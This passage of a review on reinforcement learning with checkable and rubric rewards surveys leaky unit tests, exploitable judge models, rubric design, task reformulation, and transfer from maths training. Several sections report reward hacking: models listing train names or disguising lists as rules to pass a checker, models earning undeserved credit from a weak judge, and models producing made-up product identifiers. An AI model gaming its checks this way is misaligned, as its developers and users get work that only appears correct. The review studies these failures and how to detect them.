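Training did not measurably increase the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, even in runs of 800 steps with the two other models, though a moderate increase can't be ruled out for one of them. Zhang explains this with the theory of random errors, in which wrong answers don't spread if J is positive. In the main experiment, about half of all programs passed both sets of tests. If only those programs count as correct, the original tests accepted about 18% of wrong programs and had a J of about 0.82.

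But "reason step by" started with a J of at least 0.85, and that model collapsed. The outcomes probably differed because of what the wrongly accepted answers had in common. OLMo could earn a reward on every sum by repeating the same phrase. The wrong programs that passed MBPP's tests were mostly real attempts to solve the problem, with different bugs. On the problem that produced the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. Code that mishandles odd numbers in one problem doesn't help with a problem about sorting names, so the model has no single habit to learn.

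Leaky tests also distort the reward less than wrong keys do. A test suite that accepts a faulty program normally accepts correct ones too, so correct programs still earn reward, whereas a wrong key rejects every right answer to its question. This may be why making 10% of the keys wrong lowered scores by 1.5 points while leaky tests had almost no effect, though the studies also differ in task, model size and length of training.

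Zhang's bound covers only small models, short programs and at most 800 training steps. A more capable model might find a weakness that many test suites share. On new problems of the kind whose original tests leak, the Qwen model trained with the original tests scored 1.6 points lower than the one trained with the extra tests, but a second model showed a similar difference in the opposite direction. Zhang worked alone and acknowledges that language models wrote much of the paper's code and text, so an independent replication would be valuable.

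### A reliable check of the wrong property

A checker can apply its rules perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some travelling east and some west, and asked for a general rule that explains the direction. For example, train 0 has a red car and travels east, while train 1 has a blue car and travels west. A good answer is that trains with a red car travel east.

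The checker applies the model's rule to the trains and tests whether it gives every train the right direction. It doesn't use an answer key because many rules can be correct and the same rule can be written in many forms. An answer that just lists each train's direction, such as "train 0 travels east", passes this test even though the task requires a general rule.

Helff and colleagues built a stricter checker that renames the trains and applies the rule again, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of train names fails. They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO for about 500 steps, one with each checker, and scored each copy with both checkers throughout.

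With the original checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. Egashira and colleagues produced similar plateaus by adding faults on purpose, but here nobody had done so. The copy trained with the stricter checker showed almost no gap at any point.

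Models already in use gave similar answers. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, listed names instead of giving a rule in 368 of 1,000 tasks, mostly the hard ones. GPT-5 mini did so in none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at the highest. The larger GPT-5 did so in only four. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, for example by saying that a train travels east if it has one of several individually named cars.

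Helff and colleagues conclude that such shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, because none of the models they classed as trained without it took them. This comparison between models is weaker evidence than the training experiment. OpenAI has not published how it trained its models in the comparison, so their classification is partly a guess, and two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts either. One useful comparison is between Olmo-3 32B, which took none, and Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training and took 13.

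The training experiment isolates the effect of the checker, but it has only one run per checker and one kind of puzzle. The stricter checker also closes only the loophole its designers knew about. Renaming the trains leaves their colours and lengths unchanged, so a long rule that identifies each eastbound train by its particular combination of cars would still pass, despite being no more general than a list of names.

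## What happens when a task has no single right answer?

Helff and colleagues could at least test a rule about trains by running it, but no simple program can tell good replies from bad ones when a tenant writes, "My landlord won't return my deposit because of a carpet stain that was there when I moved in. What should I do?" Several quite different replies could be good. To train on such requests, developers usually take the reward from a reward model, a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a judge marks separately.

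### Three ways to score one reply

Suppose the model advises the tenant to find photographs of the carpet from the start of the tenancy, request the deposit using a letter it has drafted, and go to a small claims court if the landlord refuses. It also gives 14 days as the landlord's deadline to pay, although such deadlines vary by place and it has no information about where the tenant lives.

A reward model might give this reply a score of 1.8, which is meaningful only relative to its scores for other replies. Because developers train the model on people's preferences, it can also reward features that the preferred replies happened to share. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models tend to overfit to superficial features such as length and formatting. The made-up deadline could even raise the score by making the reply look thorough.

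A judge needs no such training. The developer prompts it to rate the reply from 1 to 10, and it might return an 8. But the judge has to choose the criteria itself, and the 8 doesn't show whether it overlooked the deadline or detected it but gave it little weight.

A rubric lists the criteria for judging an answer. Gunjal and colleagues used the weights below for essential, important and optional criteria and for pitfalls.

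| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the tenant to collect evidence of the carpet's earlier condition | 1.0 | Yes |
| Tells the tenant to ask for the deposit in writing | 1.0 | Yes |
| Explains what to do if the landlord refuses | 0.7 | Yes |
| Provides a draft letter | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids stating a legal deadline without knowing where the tenant lives | 0.9 | No |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, or 3.0 / 3.9 = 0.77. A rubric whose only criterion is that the final answer matches the key would be an ordinary verifier.

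If the judge overlooks the deadline and wrongly marks the last criterion as met, the reward rises to 1.0. A better judge would correct that error. If the rubric writer never thought of deadlines, the last row is missing and the reward is 3.0 / 3.0, also 1.0. Every verdict is then right, so a better judge would not change the reward, and somebody has to fix the rubric.

A criterion can also reward the wrong thing. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' medical examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer calculates a total of 780 units but recommends starting with about 150, and the rubric treats 150 as essential. If another competent doctor would start with a different dose, a judge that applies the criterion correctly will penalize a defensible answer, just as an answer key does when it lists only one of several right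 answers.

### What rubrics achieve

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. In one comparison, they trained on about 3,500 of these conversations, tested on 1,000 others, and varied the information they gave the judge during training.

| What the judge saw besides the reply | HealthBench score |
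|---|---|
| Only the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |

It clearly helps to tell the judge what to look for. A reference answer added 7.8 points, and a rubric written without one added 8.1. A rubric written from a reference answer added 12.0, less than the sum of those two gains, so the two kinds of help overlap. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric, the one written without a reference answer, significantly beat the judge with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. The 3.9-point gain from writing the rubric with a reference answer is more convincing.

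In all three rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better than adding up separate marks with fixed weights. The table is therefore evidence for giving a judge detailed instructions, but it is weaker evidence about marking each criterion separately. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, did worse because it missed what mattered for each question.

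In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so a model that had learned to exploit this judge would have scored well. However, scores also rose on GPQA-Diamond, which is graded against an answer key. Rubrics can be useful even for tasks that have a key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that used checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions, and found that this combination worked better than either reward alone.

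### Judges that credit too much

GPT-4o-mini is exploitable as a judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the replies but did not influence training.

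On medical replies from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria. Of all its verdicts, 10.3% were false positives and 6.8% were false negatives. Assuming 30% of the criteria were truly met, its J was about 0.63, compared with 0.82 for GPT-OSS-120B. At either value of J, random errors would mostly slow training.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

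The share of new credits that are wrong can rise without the model getting better at exploiting the judge. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong at first, and the number of correct ones later falls from 61 to 21 while the number of wrong ones stays the same, the share rises from 39% to 65%. But the scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so the model was still gaining undeserved credit. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

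Mahmoud and colleagues sorted by cause about 53,000 cases in which a judge model wrongly credited a reply with meeting a criterion. In 36%, the reply met only part of the criterion, for example by telling a tenant to collect photographs when the criterion required photographs and a written request. In 35%, the judge credited something the reply only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the reply was on the right topic but did not make the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the split between the three causes was nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria into single ones should therefore help with either judge.

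Running a panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. The model writes ten replies to each prompt with the rubric in view. It then computes how probable those same replies are with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

Both averages are per token. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to write what the rubric rewards without seeing the rubric. Within each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was at least 0.91. The gap also peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which criteria the judge was misapplying.

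*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a kind of panel that uses less compute, in which one stronger judge regrades the replies every 20 steps. A widening gap between the two judges' scores is the warning sign, since a constant gap only shows that one judge is consistently more generous. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that gives a judge known biases, much as Egashira and colleagues added faults to a perfect verifier.

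Mahmoud and colleagues did only one training run per setting, and their panel consists of language models, which may share blind spots with the judges they were checking. But the pattern recurred when they trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter models using GPT-4o-mini.

### Rubrics that leave things out

Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, training with the rubrics made the model's replies worse in some ways. The panel members preferred the trained model's medical replies on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

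Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the reply, while only 8.6% was for being accurate or leaving something out. It's much easier to list what a good reply contains than everything that could go wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and omission criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A reply to the tenant could earn credit for mentioning mediation, a tenants' union and several disclaimers while making the advice about photographs hard to find.

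HealthBench's rubrics are similarly imbalanced, with 76.1% of their weight on including things. A rising HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence that replies are getting better overall, and this caveat applies to the results of Gunjal and colleagues. They found that removing the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect that models write poor pitfall criteria because anticipating what will go wrong takes expertise, but HealthBench may also give too little weight to the faults that these criteria would prevent.

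Mahmoud and colleagues did not test their explanation by changing the rubrics. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) came closer by training one version of a shopping assistant on checkable rewards and another on rubrics specific to each request. The rubrics raised average helpfulness from 54.8 to 69.7, but they also raised duplicate recommendations from 2.8% to 13.2% and made-up product identifiers from 11.3% to 29.5%. Adding five general criteria aimed at these side effects cut duplicates to 1.6% and made-up identifiers to 7.7%. Helpfulness fell only slightly, to 68.8, so rubrics can evidently suppress faults that someone has already noticed without losing much of the benefit.

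### Turning a request into a choice

Another approach is to change the task so that it has a right answer. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, using about 20,000 pairs of replies from existing preference datasets. For the tenant's request, one reply might recommend photographs and a letter, while the other confidently gives the 14-day deadline. The model sees both in random order, reasons about them and puts A or B in a box. A program then checks whether the letter matches the reply that the dataset marks as better.

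In early runs, training on these questions alone improved the model's reasoning on open-ended tasks but made its responses very short, which is unsurprising because the questions only call for a letter. The researchers therefore added a little ordinary training with a reward model, using about 1,000 general prompts and a weight of 0.1. The table shows the average over seven tests of chat, creative writing and instruction following.

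| Starting model | Before training | Reward model only | Multiple choice and some reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.7 | 37.5 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.0 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.4 | 37.9 | 38.4 |

The gain over the reward model was small for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the only one of the three models that had not already learned to reason at length. Nearly half of the first model's gain came from one test, AlpacaEval 2.0.

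Access to the preference pairs does not explain the result. When the researchers used the same pairs for direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the preferred reply more likely than the other one, the first model averaged 33.8. But the small reward-model component may matter a lot. The average fell from 40.8 to 35.6 when that component's prompts came from the preference datasets instead of the general collection. That 5.2-point drop is larger than the 3.3-point advantage over training with the reward model alone. A run on just the 1,000 general prompts would show how much the multiple-choice questions add, but the researchers don't report one.

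When a task is turned into a choice between fixed replies, a program can check the model's choice exactly, but the answer key still records somebody's preference. If people disagree about which reply is better, the key doesn't show it. The model can't earn reward by writing something that exploits a grader, but it can still learn superficial cues, such as picking the longer reply.

### Narrowing the question

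Zhang, Feng and colleagues make the question more specific but let the model write a full reply. One of their original prompts was "Explain how can I do machine learning trading." A rubric for that prompt must either be vague or favour one of many good explanations.

To narrow the prompt, they first collect answers from four strong models and extract the key points. One is that a trading program must not learn from data that would not have been available at the time. A language model then writes a scenario in which this point is the answer. In the scenario, a trader's program processed all the historical data before splitting it into training and test sets. It is 95% accurate on past data but loses money in live trading. The reply must identify the likely flaw and say how the trader should fix it. The rubric can now require the reply to explain that future information leaked into the training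 data.

Narrowing a question without key points can make it unusable. Without them, the rewriting model turned a question about safe testosterone levels in men into one about the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. All four sampled replies failed all six criteria, so the model being trained would have learned nothing from them. The version with key points described a powerlifter with an unusually high reading, and 10 of its 13 criteria distinguished between the four replies.

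The researchers wrote each rubric by comparing a stronger model's reply with the starting model's, and kept questions on which the starting model met 20% to 50% of the criteria. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on ArenaHard, where a language model compares replies to difficult requests.

| Version | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.0 | 51.6 |
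| Rubrics for the original questions | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Questions reworded but not narrowed | 67.1 | 51.6 |
| Questions narrowed without key points | 73.6 | 57.4 |
| Full method without the difficulty filter | 69.7 | 56.1 |
| Full method without comparing replies | 71.1 | 53.9 |
| Full method | 76.5 | 58.9 |

Training with rubrics for the original questions left the model slightly worse than before, so narrowing the questions seems to matter. The difficulty filter matters about as much, since without it the score on hard prompts also fell below the starting point. The size of the gain on hard prompts depends on the judge used for testing, and was 2.6 points instead of 5.5 when a newer version of Claude did the grading. MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, provides better evidence because it has an answer key. Accuracy on it rose from 64.5% to 68.8% in a single run.

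Specific criteria may also make a strong training judge less important. If the criterion contains the required explanation, the judge only has to find it in the reply. Replacing the 235-billion-parameter training judge with a 32-billion-parameter one barely changed the ArenaHard scores. However, these runs lasted only 60 steps, which may have been too few for the model to learn to exploit either judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score did not start to fall until after step 200.

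### Discarding questions without one answer

A simpler option is to leave out open-ended questions. For most of their training data, Sarch and colleagues kept questions with a single answer that a program could check. For a photograph of a gull, a dataset built this way could include "What kind of bird is this?", with "seagull" as the answer key, but would have to exclude "What makes this scene peaceful?" because nothing visible in the picture determines the answer.

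A language model removed questions that were vague, unrelated to the image or impossible to verify. A separate step standardized the answer keys and discarded items whose answers listed several values or could only be matched by meaning. This second step produced the gain on recognition questions described earlier.

Filtering out ambiguous questions raised scores by 1.9 points on spatial tasks but lowered them by 1.8 points on science and mathematics, and the average change over five groups of tasks was almost exactly zero. Filtering makes the reward cleaner, but it also removes training material, and some of the discarded science questions may have been useful.

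The researchers kept image captions and other open-ended requests in the training mixture but exempted them from these rules. They had a language model grade the replies from 1 to 10, with instructions to penalize self-praise. They report that the model being trained needed such tasks to keep its ability to chat about images.

### Why others remove the options

Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *FEVO*, did the opposite of Zhang, Ding and colleagues and turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. Their material included finance exams. For example, a question might list $40, $50, $60 and $80 as possible answers for the yearly interest on a $1,000 bond that pays 5%. Without the options, the correct answer is still $50, but lucky guesses become rare.

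Some multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of these statements is false?", make no sense without their options, so a model has to build a new question from one of the options. Pang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 for the rewriting, then removed results that were unclear, unsolvable or hard to check, leaving about 32,000 questions. During the reinforcement learning stage, the average score across seven tests rose from 76.7% to 85.0%. They did not train a comparison model on the original multiple-choice questions, so it is unknown how much the rewriting contributed.

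The two approaches make sense for different starting points.

| | Finance exam | Request for advice |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the task | Remove the options | Add two replies to choose from |
| Problem it reduces | Lucky guesses | Replies that exploit a learned grader |
| Problem it creates | Right answers in unexpected wording | Lucky guesses, and preferences hidden in the key |

A program can recognize $50 without any options, so on the exam the options mainly help a model that is guessing. For the tenant's request, a program can check the answer only if there are options. With two options, a model can easily guess right by luck, but because their order is random, lucky guesses mostly just slow training. A learned grader's errors often have a pattern that the model can exploit, so it can be reasonable to accept more guessing to avoid those errors.

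Removing the options from a multiple-choice question can make a learned grader necessary again. When fixed rules reject a long answer, Pang and colleagues ask a language model to recheck it. Removing the options is therefore safest for questions with short answers, such as amounts of money.

### What the new task no longer rewards

Rewriting a task can make its reward clearer but train a narrower skill. Turning the tenant's request into a multiple-choice question rewards the model for recognizing the better of two finished replies. A narrowed version might describe a tenant who has dated photographs and ask which evidence to send first. A filter that keeps only questions with one answer would drop the request. None of these approaches rewards the model for working out what this tenant most needs to know, asking where they live, and leaving out everything else.

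This can affect how a model writes, as it did in the early multiple-choice runs, where responses were very short. In the experiments with narrowed questions, the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, fell slightly from 84.0% to 82.3%, even though the judged quality of replies rose.

Still, training on a narrow skill can improve a broader one. Choosing between replies may teach a model what makes advice good, and both methods raised scores on creative writing. (The multiple-choice method also included a little creative writing in training, because the general prompts it used with the reward model came from a collection that contained some.) Most of the evidence comes from tests graded by language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that such graders could reverse their preference when the rubric was taken away. To find out whether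 a rewritten task teaches the original skill, a developer would have to give the trained model the tenant's actual request and have people who know tenancy law compare its replies with those from before training.

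## Does training on maths carry over to conversation and instructions?

If training on maths also made a model better at advising the tenant, developers would have less need for rubrics or rewritten questions. Comparing a model trained on maths with one trained on conversation doesn't establish whether this happens, because the two usually differ in both their prompts and their reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately.

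### Separating the prompts from the reward

They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant, and trained copies of it with the same PPO settings. Each copy was trained on 5,000 prompts, with 15 passes through the set. Its prompts came from one of three pools: competition problems from MATH, questions with reference answers from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or everyday requests such as finding affordable accommodation in Hong Kong. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model.

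The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and the results of two conversation tests. In both tests, a language model compares each reply with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the share of comparisons won. AlpacaEval 2 also adjusts the score for reply length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
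| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The choice of prompts and reward made little difference to scores on mathematics. Training on conversation was nearly as good as training on mathematics, except on AIME, where it reached 11.7% instead of 14.3%. Scores on conversation varied more, from 29.9% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.

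The prompts account for most of that range. With mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Keeping the reward model and switching to conversation prompts added another 26.9 points. This makes sense because two correct answers to the baker's sum differ little in ways a reward model could score, while two replies to the tenant can differ in tone, completeness and usefulness.

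Training on more questions with answer keys did not help either. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Yin and colleagues' comparison lacks a model trained with a verifier on the conversation prompts, because those prompts have no answer key.

### How much of the gain is new skill?

Training on mathematics alone raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3% to 29.9%, so some of the benefit carries over. Much of it may come from learning to write a complete answer and stop. Before training, 25.6% of the model's replies on Arena-Hard hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after training on mathematics with the verifier. The timing also fits this explanation, since the AlpacaEval 2 score had reached 27.2% after five passes through the problems and ten more passes added only 2.7 points.

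A model that already acts as an assistant has less of this to learn. When Yin and colleagues used a verifier to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, its score rose only from 20.8% to 23.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 26.0% to 27.2% on Arena-Hard. Using the reward model to train it on conversation raised the same scores to 35.1% and 45.9%.

Training on conversation may also improve mathematics partly by bringing out skill the model already has. Only 4.4% of the conversation prompts, or about 220, concerned mathematics or statistics, so the reward model could rarely reward a correct mathematical answer. Yet training on 1,000 conversation prompts was enough to raise the MATH-500 score from 71.6% to 76.4%.

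Yin and colleagues argue that the model's reasoning improved, because only 1.8% of the base model's answers on MATH-500 were badly formatted. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after training on conversation. But this count included endless repetition and restatements of the problem, so part of the fall could reflect fewer of those faults rather than better reasoning. On 90 AIME problems, the share solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 33.3% to 36.7%, a difference of three problems.

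They also suggest that the reward model may give higher rewards to correct reasoning, because the preferences it was trained on partly reflect correctness. It would then have acted as an imperfect verifier on mathematics prompts, which could explain why it worked almost as well as the actual verifier. The similar scores therefore don't show that correct answers are unimportant to training, since the reward model may also have rewarded correctness.

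### Training on both

Developers can train a model on both mathematics and conversation. Yin and colleagues tried mixing equal numbers of mathematics and conversation prompts, and also training on one set after the other.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, reward model for both | 78.6% | 12.9% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Mixed, verifier for mathematics and reward model for conversation | 81.0% | 14.1% | 46.5% | 76.3% |
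| Mathematics with verifier, then conversation with reward model | 83.2% | 14.7% | 48.8% | 80.3% |
| Conversation with reward model, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4% | 13.2% | 52.2% | 80.2% |

All four combinations kept the gains in mathematics and most of those in conversation. In the mixed runs, using a verifier for the mathematics half improved mathematics performance slightly but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.5 points. Starting with mathematics gave the best MATH-500 score, but each two-stage run had twice as much training as a mixed run, so the order may not be the reason.

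The two conversation tests gave different results when training ended with mathematics. Compared with training on conversation alone, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, while the Arena-Hard score rose slightly from 79.4% to 80.2%. The 61.2% may be a chance high, since the same run had scored only 45.1% five passes earlier. Yin and colleagues repeated only one of their settings, so differences of a few points on AlpacaEval 2 are weak evidence.

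### How solid is the gap in conversation?

The size of the gap depends on the judge model. Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the replies in the tables above. When Gemini 3.8 Flash regraded them, the lead of conversation training over mathematics training shrank from 31.3 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. Conversation training still led, as it also did with a larger starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Training with either of two smaller reward models still gave about 54% on AlpacaEval 2.

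The model trained on conversation wrote much longer replies, but length does not explain its lead on Arena-Hard, which was still 14.2 points after the scores were adjusted for length and formatting. However, no people compared the replies, and the judge and the reward model may both favour qualities that users do not. Training also lasted only 60 rounds of sampling and updating. In a longer run, the model might have learned to exploit the reward model, as happened with the weaker judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

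Models with longer training show a similar pattern. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) compared several published models that had learned long reasoning from mathematics with their own models, which they had trained with a reward model to reason before answering everyday requests. Their models scored 10 to 25 points higher on average across tests of chat and creative writing. The two groups differed in more than the subject of their training, so this evidence is weaker than that from the controlled runs.

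### Good replies and obedient replies

A judge can rate a reply highly even if it ignores the user's request to keep it under 100 words. Bhaskar and colleagues measured judged quality with AlpacaEval 2 and instruction following with IFBench, which tests instructions that code can check. After their training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 37.1% to 50.5% on AlpacaEval 2 but fell from 28.2% to 20.1% on IFBench. Most of that fall came from supervised fine-tuning, which lowered the IFBench score to 21.8% before reinforcement learning began. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 26.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost 1.7 on IFBench.

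Following instructions doesn't guarantee a good reply either. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that adding constraints to a request lowered reply quality most in the models that satisfied the most constraints. We therefore can't tell from the conversation scores whether training on mathematics makes a model better or worse at following instructions.

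### Does reasoning training make models less obedient?

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training on maths carries over to following instructions. Its test, MathIF, has 420 maths problems with one to three added instructions, such as to answer in Chinese, avoid commas or end with a set phrase. A program checks whether the answer follows all of them. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions on only 50.7% of the problems.

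Fu and colleagues also trained models on mathematics and tested them before and after, because low scores alone don't show that reasoning training made the models follow instructions poorly. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with answer keys and supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, using the same problems for both.

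Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, ran a similar before-and-after test of reinforcement learning. They used MathIF and a newer test called ReasonIF, whose instructions apply to the reasoning rather than the final answer. *ReasonIF* (2025), which introduced that test, reports that every open model it covers followed fewer than 25% of such instructions.

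The table gives the share of instructions or prompts on which the models obeyed.

| Study | Starting model | Training on mathematics | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | MathIF | 16.0% | 10.5% |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | MathIF | 16.0% | 7.9% |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement learning | MathIF | 25.0% | 25.3% |
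| Wei and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement learning | ReasonIF | 23.9% | 23.5% |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Reinforcement learning | IFEval | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | 69.2% | 42.3% |

Training on another model's solutions clearly damaged instruction following, while reinforcement learning usually did little harm. The 5.5-point fall in the first row is the largest that Fu and colleagues found with reinforcement learning alone. Their other three starting models lost 0.5 to 1.9 points, or only two to eight of the 420 problems. Adding a small reward for marking off the reasoning correctly reduced the largest fall to 1.4 points. These starting models rarely followed instructions to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall.

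Instruction-tuned models also seem to keep their general abilities after training on maths. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that this training changed general abilities, including instruction following as measured by IFEval, very little for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

### Losses that averages hide

Training on maths can make a model less flexible at following instructions even when its average score rises. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths, its average success on IFEval rose by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. After training, it always succeeded or always failed on prompts that it had previously got right only some of the time. The same happened on IFBench and with a second model, though the researchers trained each model only once.

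Such prompts give GRPO no update, so a model can become more obedient on average and yet harder to train on instructions afterwards.

Training can also make a model less likely to follow one specific instruction. To earn a reward in mathematics, a model often has to put its answer in a box. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested whether a model trained this way would still use another format when asked. Before training, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters put its answer after four hash marks in 95.5% of replies when asked to. They then trained it for 100 steps of GRPO with a reward for correct boxed answers, using five random seeds. The rate fell by 35, 36, 70 and 74 percentage points in four runs and rose by 2.5 in the fifth.

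Nearly all the replies in the four runs that did not follow the requested format used a box instead. Rewording the request helped little, so the model had not simply misread one phrase. By contrast, models trained with hash marks still used a box in at least 99.5% of replies when asked, perhaps because boxes were already familiar to them.

The spread between seeds is a reason for caution about the other studies. A researcher who had run only the fifth seed would have concluded that training on boxed answers is harmless.

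### Does long reasoning lose sight of the instruction?

Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer. If a user asks for the baker's sum in lowercase letters and the model then reasons for 5,000 words, the request is 5,000 words back when the model writes its answer. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) offers the related explanation that reasoning moves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, away from the constraints. In some of its case studies, however, reasoning helped the model follow them.

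Fu and colleagues tested the effect of length by continuing to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different limits on answer length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the share of MathIF problems on which the model followed every instruction rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, but its average accuracy in mathematics fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the share fell to 14.3% and accuracy rose to 39.8%. The direction of these changes fits their explanation, though the difference in instruction following between the two limits is only 20 problems.

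They also repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B then followed it on 59.3% of problems instead of 43.8%, but its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A nearby reminder clearly improves compliance, but repeating the instruction also gives it more emphasis. Testing a repetition at the start as well would have shown how much of the improvement depends on the instruction being close to the answer.

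Length can't be the whole explanation. Huan and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on solutions that the stronger model had written with its long reasoning mode switched off, and the IFEval score still fell to 41.4%, about as low as after training on long reasoning. They found that supervised fine-tuning shifted the model's word probabilities much more than reinforcement learning did, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics. Training on another model's text may therefore impair instruction following whether the text is long or short.

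Fu and colleagues also see a conflict between correctness and instruction following within single answers, because answers with both qualities were rarer than answers with only one of them. But this would happen even if the two qualities were unrelated, as long as a model solved fewer than half the problems and followed the instructions in fewer than half its answers, as three of the four models they examined did. In Wei and colleagues' MathIF results after mathematics training, 47.2% of answers were correct and 25.3% followed the instructions. If the two qualities were unrelated, 11.9% of answers would have both, and 11.8% did.

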